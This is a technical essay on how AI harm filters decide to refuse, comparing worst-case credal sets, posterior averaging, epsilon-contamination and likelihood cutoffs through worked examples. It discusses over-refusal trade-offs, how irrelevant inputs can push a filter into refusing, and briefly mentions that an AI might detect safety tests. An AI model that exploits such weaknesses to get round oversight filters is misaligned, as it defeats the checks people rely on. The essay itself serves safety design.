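# How the set of hypotheses a harm filter takes seriously determines how often it refuses

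## How a set of hypotheses becomes a refusal

A harm filter allows or refuses an AI system's proposed action or answer according to an estimate of its probability of harm. This probability is hard to estimate because past data rarely single out one hypothesis about how the world works, and hypotheses that fit the data about equally well can imply very different outcomes for the same action. Some researchers have therefore proposed filters that keep a set of hypotheses and refuse an action if its probability of harm is too high under any of them. How often such a filter refuses, and which dangerous actions it lets through, depends on which hypotheses are in the set.

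*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a filter that checks each of a mental-health chatbot's replies before the user sees it. The filter is meant to prevent severe damage to the mental health of people who were well when they started using the chatbot. Suppose a user writes that their family is plotting against them, and the chatbot drafts a warm reply that agrees. Under one hypothesis, nearly all such users are describing an ordinary family quarrel, and sympathy does no damage. Under another, a fair number are at the start of a psychotic episode, and agreement makes it worse. The transcripts available to the designers may fit both hypotheses, but the filter still has to release or withhold the reply.

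Withholding an answer can itself be risky. Bengio and colleagues assume a setting where silence is the safe default, and they note that settings where silence carries its own risk need a separate analysis. A distressed user who gets no answer may well be in such a setting.

### Hypotheses, weights and the threshold

A hypothesis is one candidate account of how the world works. It assigns probabilities to the data seen so far and to harm from each action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees for a filter of this kind and calls each hypothesis a "theory". The paper treats harm as a yes-or-no event, so designers can use any definition of harm that fits that form. The set of hypotheses also covers different readings of the safety rule, so two hypotheses can match on every fact but differ on whether an outcome counts as harm.

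Each hypothesis starts with a prior, its weight before any data arrive. A common choice favours simple accounts. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a research plan for a non-agentic AI that could serve as a harm filter, the prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the hypothesis down, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the data that actually came in. The posterior combines the two:

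posterior of hypothesis *i* = prior(*i*) × likelihood(*i*) ÷ the sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses

The credal set is the set of probability distributions that the filter treats as live possibilities. Here its members are simply the hypotheses that the designer's rule lets in, and any such rule is a plausibility cutoff. The upper probability of harm from an action *a*, written U(*a*), is the highest probability that any member of the set gives to harm from *a*. (For an infinite set it is the smallest number that no member exceeds.) The harm threshold T is the level above which the filter refuses:

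refuse *a* if U(*a*) > T

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues uses the example of a committee to explain why a filter would take the highest figure. The members are wise people whose theories fit the data equally well, and one of them has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If they vote with equal weights, the member who is right about a danger may be outvoted. If the committee instead adopts the highest harm probability that any member gives, the true probability cannot be higher, because the correct member's figure was among those compared. Any action that passes therefore has a true harm probability below the threshold.

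That argument fails if the true hypothesis is not in the set. The formal results depend on an assumption called realizability, which means that the true hypothesis is among those considered and has positive prior weight. Real hypotheses also differ in credibility, and a set that admitted all of them would include one that predicts disaster from any action, so the filter needs a cutoff.

### Where the pieces come from

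One reason to check actions one at a time is that testing has limits. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes safety tests as spot checks. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but a passed test may only mean that the testers did not think of the dangerous case or that the system detected the test. A filter that runs during use can estimate the risk of each action as it comes up.

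The guardrail belongs to a wider programme for AI with quantitative safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into a world model, which predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects, and a verifier, which checks the AI against the specification. The world model can be a single model, a set of models, or a probability distribution over them. The choice matters most under Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can put a number on, such as uncertainty about human behaviour. For this case, the paper suggests that the model list an unweighted set of ways each person might behave and that the verifier confirm safety for every one, which is the same rule the committee uses.

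Sets of probabilities are much older than AI safety. The name "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who discussed degrees of uncertainty in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes Levi's view that a person can know their own state of mind perfectly well and still judge that, given the evidence, any single probability would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The same survey credits Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* with establishing "imprecise probability" as the field's usual name.

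The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses an urn problem from Daniel Ellsberg that shows what a set of probabilities can express and a single number cannot. The urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Averaging evenly over the possible mixtures gives 1/3 for blue too, so the two colours look alike. Suppose that one action does harm if the marble is red, another does harm if it is blue, and T is 0.5. A filter that uses the set allows the red action, whose upper probability is 1/3, and refuses the blue one, whose upper probability is 2/3, while a filter that uses the average allows both.

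Formal definitions of a credal set usually require more than a list of hypotheses. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a closed, convex set of probability measures, where convex means that it contains every weighted average of its members. Levi required convexity too. This requirement doesn't change what a harm filter refuses, because a weighted average of several harm probabilities never exceeds the largest. A list of four hypotheses therefore has the same upper probabilities as the set of all their mixtures and produces the same refusals.

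The philosophers' sets differ from the filters in how they handle new evidence. On the standard account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each member of the set is updated separately, and a member is dropped only if it gave the evidence a probability of zero. A hypothesis therefore stays even if it made the evidence very improbable. An early remedy, which Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982, resembles the cutoffs in today's filters. It gives each probability function a degree of reliability and uses only the functions above a chosen level. In their tennis example, someone who knows that two players are evenly matched and someone who has heard of neither may both say that the server has a 50% chance of winning. Only figures near 50% are reliable for the first person, but a wide range of figures is reliable for the second, so more of them pass the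 cutoff.

### What widening the set does

A designer thus controls which hypotheses the filter admits and how much harm it tolerates. These choices call for different kinds of judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society settle the tolerable level of risk by collective deliberation. Choosing which hypotheses to admit is primarily a question about evidence. The designer must decide how badly a hypothesis may fit the evidence, or how improbable it may have been to begin with, before the filter drops it.

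T also applies to one action at a time, which makes it look stricter than it is. If twenty-five actions each carry an independent 5% chance of harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 72%. Bengio and colleagues therefore keep a separate limit for the whole deployment.

The effect of admitting more hypotheses takes two lines to prove. Let S be a credal set and S′ a larger set that contains S.

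1. Every member of S is also in S′, so the highest harm probability in S′ is at least as high as the highest in S: U(*a*) under S′ ≥ U(*a*) under S, for every action *a*.
2. If U(*a*) > T under S, then U(*a*) > T under S′, so the filter with S′ refuses everything that the filter with S refuses, and perhaps more.

The refusal rate, the share of proposed actions that the filter blocks, can therefore only rise or stay the same as the set grows. Missed harms are actions the filter allows although their true harm probability exceeds T. Their number can only fall or stay the same, because the true probability does not depend on the set and the filter allows no new actions. Over-refusals, where the filter blocks an action whose true harm probability is below T, can only rise or stay the same. The proof does not show that widening the set is worthwhile, since the filter may block a hundred more harmless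 actions without catching any more harmful ones.

The result holds for fixed data, a fixed T and a fixed list of proposals. If an agent reacts to a refusal by proposing something else, the list changes and the counts may rise or fall. Changing T also changes which actions count as missed harms. Suppose an action has a true harm probability of 0.03 and the filter estimates it at 0.01. The filter allows the action whether T is 0.05 or 0.02, but the action counts as a missed harm only at 0.02, where its true probability is above T. A stricter threshold can therefore increase the number of missed harms even when the filter allows the same actions, so comparisons between widths only make sense at the same T.

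### Averaging instead

Alternatively, a filter can keep every hypothesis and average their predictions. This posterior-average filter multiplies each hypothesis's harm probability by its posterior weight, adds up the results and refuses if the sum exceeds T. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues for averaging instead of ordinary training, because the latter can leave a neural network assigning all its probability to one of several equally good explanations. If two explanations fit equally well and one of them makes harm nearly certain, the average is about one half, and the filter refuses at any sensible threshold.

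Averaging gives a very different result when the alarming hypothesis has little weight, because a hypothesis with weight *w* and harm probability *h* adds only *w* × *h* to the total. If T is 0.05, a hypothesis under which harm is certain can cause a refusal by itself only if it has more than 5% of the posterior.

Whether this is a defect depends on how far one trusts the weights. If they are right, a 0.7% chance that an action carries a 60% risk amounts to a risk of about 0.4%, and refusing the action at a threshold of 5% is a mistake. The reason to use the highest figure is that the weights may be wrong. They depend on a prior that somebody chose, and a modest change in the prior can multiply the weight of a rare hypothesis several times. The 2025 research plan leaves open whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about the choice of theories. Its filter combines both ideas, issuing a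 warning if the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold or if harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety goals.

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues uses a single posterior instead of a credal set and replaces the fixed threshold with a log-odds margin. The filter withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), by at least a set amount compared with withholding it. The margin measures relative change, so a rise in harm probability from 0.001 to 0.011 adds 2.4 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.200 to 0.210 adds only 0.06. A dangerous reading of the situation affects the estimate through its posterior weight, so a reading with very little weight still does little to move the filter towards refusal.

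### An example with four hypotheses

Consider a filter with four hypotheses, three proposed actions and T = 0.05.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Hypothesis 4 | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | |
| Likelihood relative to the best | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | |
| Posterior | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.028 | 0.007 | |
| Harm from action A | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.0014 |
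| Harm from action B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0073 |
| Harm from action C | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.0064 |

The posteriors come from multiplying each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.500, 0.150, 0.019 and 0.005, and dividing by the total of 0.674. All three averages are far below 0.05, so the posterior-average filter allows every action. For the filter that uses the highest figure, the outcome depends on who is in the set:

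| Hypotheses in the set | U(A) | U(B) | U(C) | Refusals at T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | none |
| 1, 2 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | none |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.01 | B |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | C |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.60 | B and C |

The filter allows action A whichever hypotheses it admits. It refuses B only if it admits hypothesis 3, and C only if it admits hypothesis 4. Both refusals are over-refusals if hypothesis 1 is true, but if hypothesis 3 is true, a filter that leaves it out allows B despite a one-in-five chance of harm. Width is the gap between the highest and lowest harm probabilities that the set allows. For action C, it is 0.003 with the first two hypotheses and 0.599 with all four. Hypothesis 4 accounts for nearly all of that difference, though it has less than 1% of the posterior. A filter that averaged over the hypotheses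 would refuse C only if the weight of hypothesis 4 rose to about 8%, and B only if the weight of hypothesis 3 rose to about 24%.

A designer could get the same refusals from averaging by cutting T to 0.005, so that B and C fail and A passes. But averaging would then also refuse an action with a harm probability of 0.01 under every hypothesis. The set filter at T = 0.05 allows that action at any width. Widening the set blocks actions on which the hypotheses disagree, without blocking small risks on which they agree.

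Taking the highest figure can be less cautious than averaging when the set is narrow. With all four hypotheses in the set, U(*a*) is at least as high as the average, since no average exceeds its largest term. With only hypotheses 1 and 2 in the set, U(B) is 0.004, which is below the average of 0.0073, because the average still gives hypothesis 3 a small weight and the set excludes it. At T = 0.005, the averaging filter would refuse B and the set filter would allow it.

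Hypotheses 3 and 4 are both marginal. Hypothesis 3 had a reasonable prior probability but fits the data badly, with a tenth of the best likelihood, while hypothesis 4 had a low prior probability but fits as well as hypothesis 2. If a designer loosens a cutoff on posterior weight, the filter admits hypothesis 3 first and starts to refuse B. If the cutoff is on fit alone, the filter admits hypothesis 4 first and starts to refuse C.

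## Contamination neighbourhoods: allowing for a fixed share of error

A designer can also widen a filter without ruling on each hypothesis in turn. Epsilon-contamination starts from a single reference distribution and allows for the possibility that a share ε of it is wrong. The credal set consists of all mixtures of the form

(1 − ε) × reference distribution + ε × any other distribution

The set contains only the reference when ε is 0 and every possible distribution when ε is 1. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) uses such mixtures to describe doubt about a prior, with ε as the amount of error the analyst thinks possible. *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (Sivaganesan, 1993) traces the use of these mixtures for posterior probabilities to a 1973 paper by Peter Huber.

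A harm filter can apply ε-contamination either to its final estimate of harm or to its prior before updating on the data. The same ε produces very different refusal rates in the two cases.

### Contaminating the estimate

Let *p* be the filter's estimate of the probability of harm from an action, for instance the posterior average. The contaminating distribution may give harm any probability from 0 to 1, and the highest mixture comes from setting it to 1:

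U = (1 − ε) × *p* + ε

The lowest mixture is (1 − ε) × *p*, so the width is exactly ε for every action, whether the hypotheses agree about it or not. Putting U > T and solving for *p* gives the refusal rule:

refuse if *p* > (T − ε) ÷ (1 − ε)

With T = 0.05, an ε of 0.02 makes the filter refuse whenever *p* is above 0.031, and an ε of 0.04 lowers that cutoff to 0.010. Once ε reaches T, the filter refuses every action with any estimated risk, so a designer who allows even a one-in-twenty chance that the estimate is worthless cannot run a filter at a 5% threshold.

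Below that point, raising ε has the same effect on refusals as lowering T. A filter with T = 0.05 and ε = 0.02 refuses the same actions as one with T = 0.031 and no contamination, and so does one with T = 0.10 and ε = 0.072. Someone who sees only the estimates and the refusals cannot tell which of the three is running. A company that must meet a published threshold could therefore describe the same behaviour as caution about its model or as a low tolerance for harm. The difference matters for scoring the filter, because T determines which blocks count as over-refusals.

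In the four-hypothesis example, with the posterior average as *p*, the filter starts to refuse B when ε passes 0.043, C when it passes 0.044 and A when it passes 0.049. The useful settings of ε span only about half a percentage point. As with a lower T, the filter ranks actions by *p* alone, so if an action has a 0.01 probability of harm under every hypothesis, the filter would refuse it at an ε of about 0.040, before it refuses any of these three.

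### Contaminating the prior

If the filter contaminates the prior instead, conditioning on the data also updates the contamination. Let π(*i*) be the reference prior of hypothesis *i*, *L*(*i*) its likelihood and *h*(*i*) the probability of harm it assigns to the action. The reference marginal likelihood *m* is the sum of π(*i*) × *L*(*i*) over all hypotheses. The upper probability follows in three steps.

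1. The contaminated prior gives hypothesis *i* the weight (1 − ε) × π(*i*) + ε × *q*(*i*), where *q* is any set of weights that add up to 1.
2. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior harm probability of [(1 − ε) × *m* × *p* + ε × Σ *q*(*i*) × *L*(*i*) × *h*(*i*)] ÷ [(1 − ε) × *m* + ε × Σ *q*(*i*) × *L*(*i*)].
3. This fraction is a weighted average of the values it takes when all of *q* sits on a single hypothesis. An average never exceeds its largest term, so the worst case always puts the whole contamination on one hypothesis *j*.

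The upper posterior probability of harm is therefore

U = the maximum over *j* of [(1 − ε) × *m* × *p* + ε × *L*(*j*) × *h*(*j*)] ÷ [(1 − ε) × *m* + ε × *L*(*j*)]

The likelihoods can be in any units because a common factor cancels. In the example, *m* is 0.674. For action C, *m* × *p* is 0.00429, and the worst choice of *j* is hypothesis 4, with a likelihood of 0.5 and a harm probability of 0.60. At ε = 0.1, the numerator is 0.00386 + 0.03 and the denominator is 0.6066 + 0.05, so U(C) is 0.052 and the filter refuses C. For action B, the worst choice is hypothesis 3. Its likelihood is only 0.1, so U(B) is 0.010 and the filter allows B.

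| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference estimate *p* | 0.0014 | 0.0073 | 0.0064 |
| U at ε = 0.1, estimate contaminated | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| Refusal begins at ε of about | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| U at ε = 0.1, prior contaminated | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| Refusal begins at ε of about | never | 0.66 | 0.097 |

The lower half of the table assumes that contamination can add probability only to the four listed hypotheses. The filter can then never refuse A, since no hypothesis gives A a harm probability above 0.01. It refuses C at a much smaller ε than B because contamination can make up for a low prior but does little to offset a poor fit to the data. At ε = 0.1, contamination can raise the prior of hypothesis 4 from 0.01 to 0.109, nearly eleven times its original value. The prior of hypothesis 3 rises only from 0.19 to 0.271, and the data then lower that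 hypothesis's probability again.

Raising ε from 0 to 1 moves this filter from averaging over the hypotheses to taking the highest figure among all four. At ε = 1 the reference prior has no influence, and the upper probabilities equal those of the full set. A designer can choose a value in between if averaging seems to rely too heavily on the prior and the full set seems to trigger refusals too easily. The formula doesn't determine ε, but Peter Walley proposed a way to calibrate it.

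Berger and Berliner mainly study another use of the same class. They select a single "good" prior from it, the one that makes the observed data most probable, and use only that prior. In the example, this rule puts the contamination on hypothesis 1, which fits the data best, and the estimate for C falls from 0.0064 to 0.0056. A filter built that way would be slightly more permissive than one that uses plain averaging. How cautious a filter is therefore depends on both the size of the neighbourhood and how the filter chooses within it.

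### Hypotheses that evidence cannot wear down

This example depends heavily on the limit to four hypotheses. The definition of epsilon-contamination allows any other distribution, including some that predict harm and fit the data as well as any hypothesis could.

A hypothesis can match the reference in every prediction about the data so far and then predict certain harm from the next action. For the mental-health chatbot, one such hypothesis is that every past conversation went as the designers' model expected and that the next reply will cause a breakdown. Its likelihood is *m* and its harm probability is 1, so the formula for prior contamination reduces to (1 − ε) × *p* + ε, the formula for contaminating the estimate. More transcripts of the same kind cannot lower this figure, because the hypothesis and the reference give each of them the same probability. Contaminating the estimate therefore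 amounts to always suspecting a danger that no data so far could have revealed. A designer may have grounds for that suspicion, but it then applies equally to every action.

A hypothesis can also fit the data better than the reference does. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, every transcript was certain to come out word for word as it did, and harm comes next. Its likelihood stays at 1 while *m* shrinks with every new observation, so its posterior weight grows towards 1, even if ε is tiny and the observations have nothing to do with harm.

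The choice of contamination class matters at least as much as ε. Berger and Berliner consider the class of all contaminations and two narrower ones. One contains only symmetric contaminations with a single peak, and the other contains only those that leave the whole mixture with a single peak. Requiring a single peak prevents the contamination from concentrating on one remote hypothesis and giving almost no weight to its neighbours.

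Sivaganesan worked out how much this helps for an unknown quantity with a normal prior (mean 0, variance 2) and one measurement *x* with an error variance of 1. He took the interval that holds 95% of the reference posterior and calculated how far that 95% can move at ε = 0.1. The upper row below gives his results when the mixture must keep its single peak in the same place. The lower row gives the results of the prior-contamination formula without this restriction.

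| Allowed contamination | Range when *x* = 1 | Range when *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Must keep the single peak | 0.945 to 0.951 | 0.861 to 0.963 |
| Anything | 0.862 to 0.959 | 0.552 to 0.973 |

If an action does harm whenever the quantity lies outside the interval, its upper probability of harm at *x* = 3 is 0.14 under the restriction and 0.45 without it. Both ranges are much wider at *x* = 3 than at *x* = 1, and 3 is also further from the value expected under the prior. So a filter that uses either range becomes more cautious when the data are far from what the prior predicts, which is probably what a designer wants.

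The single-peak restriction only makes sense if the hypotheses lie along a scale, such as the strength of a drug's side effect. A list of unordered hypotheses has no peak to preserve, so the designer has to restrict the contaminating class in some other way, for example by naming its members or by removing hypotheses that fit badly. Gustafson, in *Local sensitivity of posterior expectations*, found that the class of changes to the prior also has to become less rich as the number of parameters grows, or the measures of sensitivity stop behaving sensibly as data accumulate.

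### When new evidence widens the bounds

A filter that uses a set of probabilities can become less certain no matter what it learns, an effect known as dilation. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) gives an example with two coin flips. Each flip is fair, but nobody knows how the flips are related. They might always match, never match, or match some of the time. Before the first flip, the probability of heads on the second is 1/2. Once the first result is known, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whether the first flip landed heads or tails.

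The same thing can turn a permission into a refusal. Suppose the reference gives an action a harm probability of 0.02, and the designer sets ε = 0.02 and allows any contamination. The bounds are 0.0196 and 0.0396, so the filter allows the action at T = 0.05. Now somebody tosses a fair coin, which the reference treats as unrelated to the harm, and reports the result to the filter. The contamination can consist of a hypothesis that this result was certain and that harm follows. With *m* = 0.5 and a likelihood of 1, the upper probability becomes

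U = (0.98 × 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.02) ÷ (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02) = 0.058

and the filter refuses. The calculation is the same for heads and tails. Further tosses make things worse:

| Coin tosses reported | Lower probability of harm | Upper probability of harm | Decision at T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0396 | allow |
| 1 | 0.0192 | 0.058 | refuse |
| 2 | 0.0185 | 0.094 | refuse |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.41 | refuse |
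| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.96 | refuse |

Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that a contamination neighbourhood dilates an event when ε exceeds a threshold that depends on how strongly the reference links the event to the evidence. If the two are independent under the reference, any ε above zero is enough. This is a problem for a filter that reads long transcripts, because most of what it reads is irrelevant to harm and each irrelevant detail lowers *m*. A filter that conditioned on a summary of the conversation would refuse less often than one that conditioned on every word, even if the extra words were irrelevant to harm.

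Opinions differ on whether dilation is a fault. It conflicts with a well-known Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention two other researchers who suggested, in an expert-system setting, not gathering the information that causes dilation. Constantinos Goutis, in a comment published with the paper, defends the wider bounds. He argues that the relation between the two events was always unknown, and that the precise figure of 1/2 had concealed this uncertainty. His argument is persuasive for the two flips, where a real connection might exist, but much less so for a coin that somebody tosses to disrupt a filter.

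Informative data reduce the problem. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that, for one class of priors, dilation cannot occur if some possible result would favour every hypothesis on one side of the question over every hypothesis on the other. They had no measure of how often dilation affects events people care about, and advised robust Bayesians neither to worry about it nor to dismiss it.

They also found that whether dilation occurs depends on a neighbourhood's shape, not its size. Density-ratio neighbourhoods, which *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness* (2024) lists alongside epsilon-contamination among the standard classes, have a shape that avoids it. In such a neighbourhood, the odds between any two hypotheses differ from the reference odds by at most a factor of *k*. Updating multiplies both odds by the same likelihood ratio, so the posterior odds also stay within a factor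 of *k* of the reference posterior odds, however much data arrives. In the four-hypothesis example, the filter would start to refuse B at a *k* of about 11 and C at about 12, and would never refuse A.

The drawback of limiting each hypothesis to *k* times its reference weight is that a hypothesis with no reference weight stays at zero. Contamination can bring in a hypothesis that the designer left out, which is one of the better reasons for using it.

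### The brittleness results

In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) allow for errors in the hypotheses themselves by replacing each hypothesis with all the distributions within a small distance of it. One distance they use is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They compute the highest and lowest posterior values of some quantity across the enlarged class. If the data are continuous and the measurements are fine enough, the range between these values is at least as wide as it was before any data arrived. This holds for any distance above zero and any number of data points.

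For a harm filter, the theorem would mean that the upper probability of harm is at least as high as under the most alarming hypothesis with positive prior weight, and that evidence would never lower it. The filter would behave as if it admitted every hypothesis, with no plausibility cutoff.

In one example, an analyst estimates a mean from a single measurement at 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the original model, a parameter between 0 and 1 determines where the probability concentrates, and the posterior estimate of the mean is 1/2. The altered model differs only in that, for every parameter value below 0.999, it cuts the density by a factor of a billion in a tiny gap around 1/2. The gap is so narrow that the two models are practically the same in total variation. But the measurement fell in the gap, so nearly all parameter values become very improbable under the altered model, and its estimate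 of the mean is close to 1. In the contamination formula, the alteration lowers *m* by making the harmless hypotheses fit badly, rather than adding weight to a harmful one.

Knowing more about the distribution doesn't necessarily help. Owhadi and colleagues show that the bounds can remain as wide as possible even when the analyst has fixed the prior for any finite number of the distribution's features, such as its mean and variance, but left infinitely many others open. Inference is robust, however, when the number of possible outcomes is finite. They illustrate this with a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads. If a randomly chosen coin lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is about 0.91, and someone who wrongly believes that the bag holds 100 coins gets nearly the same answer.

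They regard the instability as a drawback that comes with learning. In another example, the prior upper bound on a quantity is 0.5, and every distribution in the class must give the observed data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. At α = 1, all the distributions fit the data equally well, so the bound stays at 0.5 and nothing can be learned. The upper bound rises to 0.8 at α = 2 and 0.99 at α = 10. If the tolerance applies to each data point separately, it compounds. A tolerance of 1% per point gives an upper bound of 0.73 after 50 points and more than 0.999 after 500.

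Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. They object that the extreme models contain notches exactly where the data fell, and nobody could have placed the notches beforehand. In one of their examples, four data points between 0.15 and 0.40 give a posterior mean of 0.26 for a parameter whose true value is 0.30. The construction can push that mean close to 1 by making the data impossible under every parameter value below 0.99. Under the remaining hypothesis, the probability of four points that low was about 10⁻³⁸. They conclude that the class of models is too large, because it contains a model tailored to every possible dataset.

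Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst cases in this kind of analysis always depend on the data, so the objection would rule out robust Bayesian analysis altogether. That seems too strong, because an analyst can keep the worst-case method and still exclude models that nobody would have proposed in advance, just as Berger and Berliner exclude priors with extra peaks. But this dependence on the data does pose a real risk for harm filters. A filter computes its upper probability after the data arrive, and a program that searches a large class for the highest figure will find a model tailored to the data if the class contains one. The designer has to keep such models out of the class, since the filter cannot detect that they are contrived.

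Michael Evans raises a different objection in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*. He points out that real measurements have finite accuracy, so every statistical problem is finite and continuous models are only approximations to it. He would distrust any paradox that disappears when everything is finite. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in a blog post also titled *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, agree that dividing the data into coarse enough cells restores robustness, but add that the analyst gives up some ability to converge on the truth. A chatbot transcript is finite too, but there are so many possible transcripts that any particular one is extremely improbable, so finiteness alone does little to make a text filter robust.

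At the end of 2013, the statistician Larry Wasserman wrote in *Wasserman on Wasserman* that the brittleness papers "remain unanswered in my opinion". *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) still described it as a matter of current research whether coarsening the data gives robust inferences in general.

Later work has found conditions under which posteriors are stable. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves, under mild assumptions, that a small enough change in the prior or the log-likelihood changes the posterior by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) extends this kind of bound to larger changes in the prior. These theorems are compatible with brittleness because they use a different measure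 of distance. Cutting a density by a factor of a billion at the observed data point hardly changes the distribution in total variation, but it lowers the log-likelihood there by about 21, which is not a small change.

The multiple in such a bound can still be large. For prior contamination, the formula gives it directly. When ε is small, each unit of ε added to hypothesis *j* raises the estimate by

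*L*(*j*) × (*h*(*j*) − *p*) ÷ *m*

For action C and hypothesis 4 this is 0.44, so an ε of 0.01 adds about 0.004 to the estimated harm. For hypotheses close to the best fit, the ratio *L*(*j*) ÷ *m* tends to grow with the amount of data, because the reference spreads its weight over many hypotheses that the data have since discredited. Gustafson and Wasserman, in *Local sensitivity diagnostics for Bayesian inference*, found that several measures of sensitivity to the prior grow in proportion to *n* to the power *k*/2, where *n* is the number of data points and *k* here is the number of parameters. With ten parameters, four times as much data makes these measures about a thousand times larger. They also found that suitable restrictions on the class of priors slow this growth. If a designer fixes ε and leaves the contaminating class unrestricted, the refusal rate may therefore rise as the filter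 collects more data, even when the proposed actions are no more dangerous.

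## Likelihood-ratio cutoffs: dropping hypotheses that fit badly

A likelihood-ratio cutoff compares every hypothesis with the one that fits the data best, and drops those that do much worse:

admit hypothesis *i* if *L*(*i*) ≥ λ × the highest likelihood of any hypothesis

*L*(*i*) is again the likelihood of hypothesis *i*, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.01, a hypothesis stays in the set until the data are more than a hundred times as probable under the best hypothesis as under it. Lowering λ widens the set.

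### Sets that never narrow

The rule addresses a problem with standard updating, which drops a member only if the data rule it out completely. Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, describe a delivery robot that falls down a flight of stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake broke or ten did, depending on the height of the stairs. A passer-by reports that the first 100 are intact, which ought to count against ten breakages. But one member of the robot's set assigns probability 1 to one breakage and the other assigns probability 1 to ten, and conditioning on the report leaves both probabilities at 1. They would stay there even if the first 990 were reported intact. Yet the report about the first 100 is only 0.39 times as probable under ten breakages as under one, and a report that the first 990 are intact is about 4 × 10⁻²²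 times as probable, so any sensible λ would remove the ten-breakage hypothesis after that second report.

Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses a coin of unknown bias, an example adapted from the philosopher James M. Joyce. Someone with no evidence about the coin might admit every prior over its bias, including one equivalent to having already seen a million tails. After a thousand heads in a row, that prior still gives heads only a 0.1% chance on the next flip. However long the run of heads, the set includes priors extreme enough to keep the range for the next flip at 0 to 1. A harm filter in this position would refuse forever. A cutoff of 0.01 removes the million-tails prior after a single head, because that prior gave heads a probability of about one in a million.

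Philosophers disagree about how common the problem is. Vallinder argues that it affects almost every belief of a person whose set contains all the probability functions compatible with the evidence, and that the solution is to let the choice of starting set be partly subjective. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise credences avoids it. The problem matters in practice for a filter because a cautious designer will be tempted to start with a very wide set.

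Small imperfections in the data can also cause inertia. Cattaneo's *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* considers ten trials, with seven successes reported in the first nine, and a set of priors whose expected success rates run from 0 to 1. If the reports are always correct, standard updating puts the lower probability of success on the tenth trial at 0.7. If each report has any chance of being wrong, however small, it drops to 0. If "success" means a harmless reply, even a tiny rate of labelling error therefore raises the upper probability of harm from 0.3 to 1. With a likelihood cutoff of 0.01, the lower probability of success is 0.701 with perfect reports, 0.704 with a 1% error rate and 0.727 with a 10% error rate.

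### From reliability to likelihood

Gärdenfors and Sahlin had already proposed in 1982 to drop probability functions whose reliability fell below a threshold, which depended on how much risk the decision-maker would accept. But they did not define reliability precisely, so their proposal did not provide a way to compute which functions to keep.

*Learning Under Ambiguity*, by the economists Epstein and Schneider (2007), uses a likelihood-ratio test instead. In their model, a theory consists of a prior and an account of how each past observation arose. The decision-maker keeps a theory if it made the data at least λ times as probable as the best theory did, and updates only the theories that pass. She repeats the test on the whole history after every observation, so a theory that failed earlier can return.

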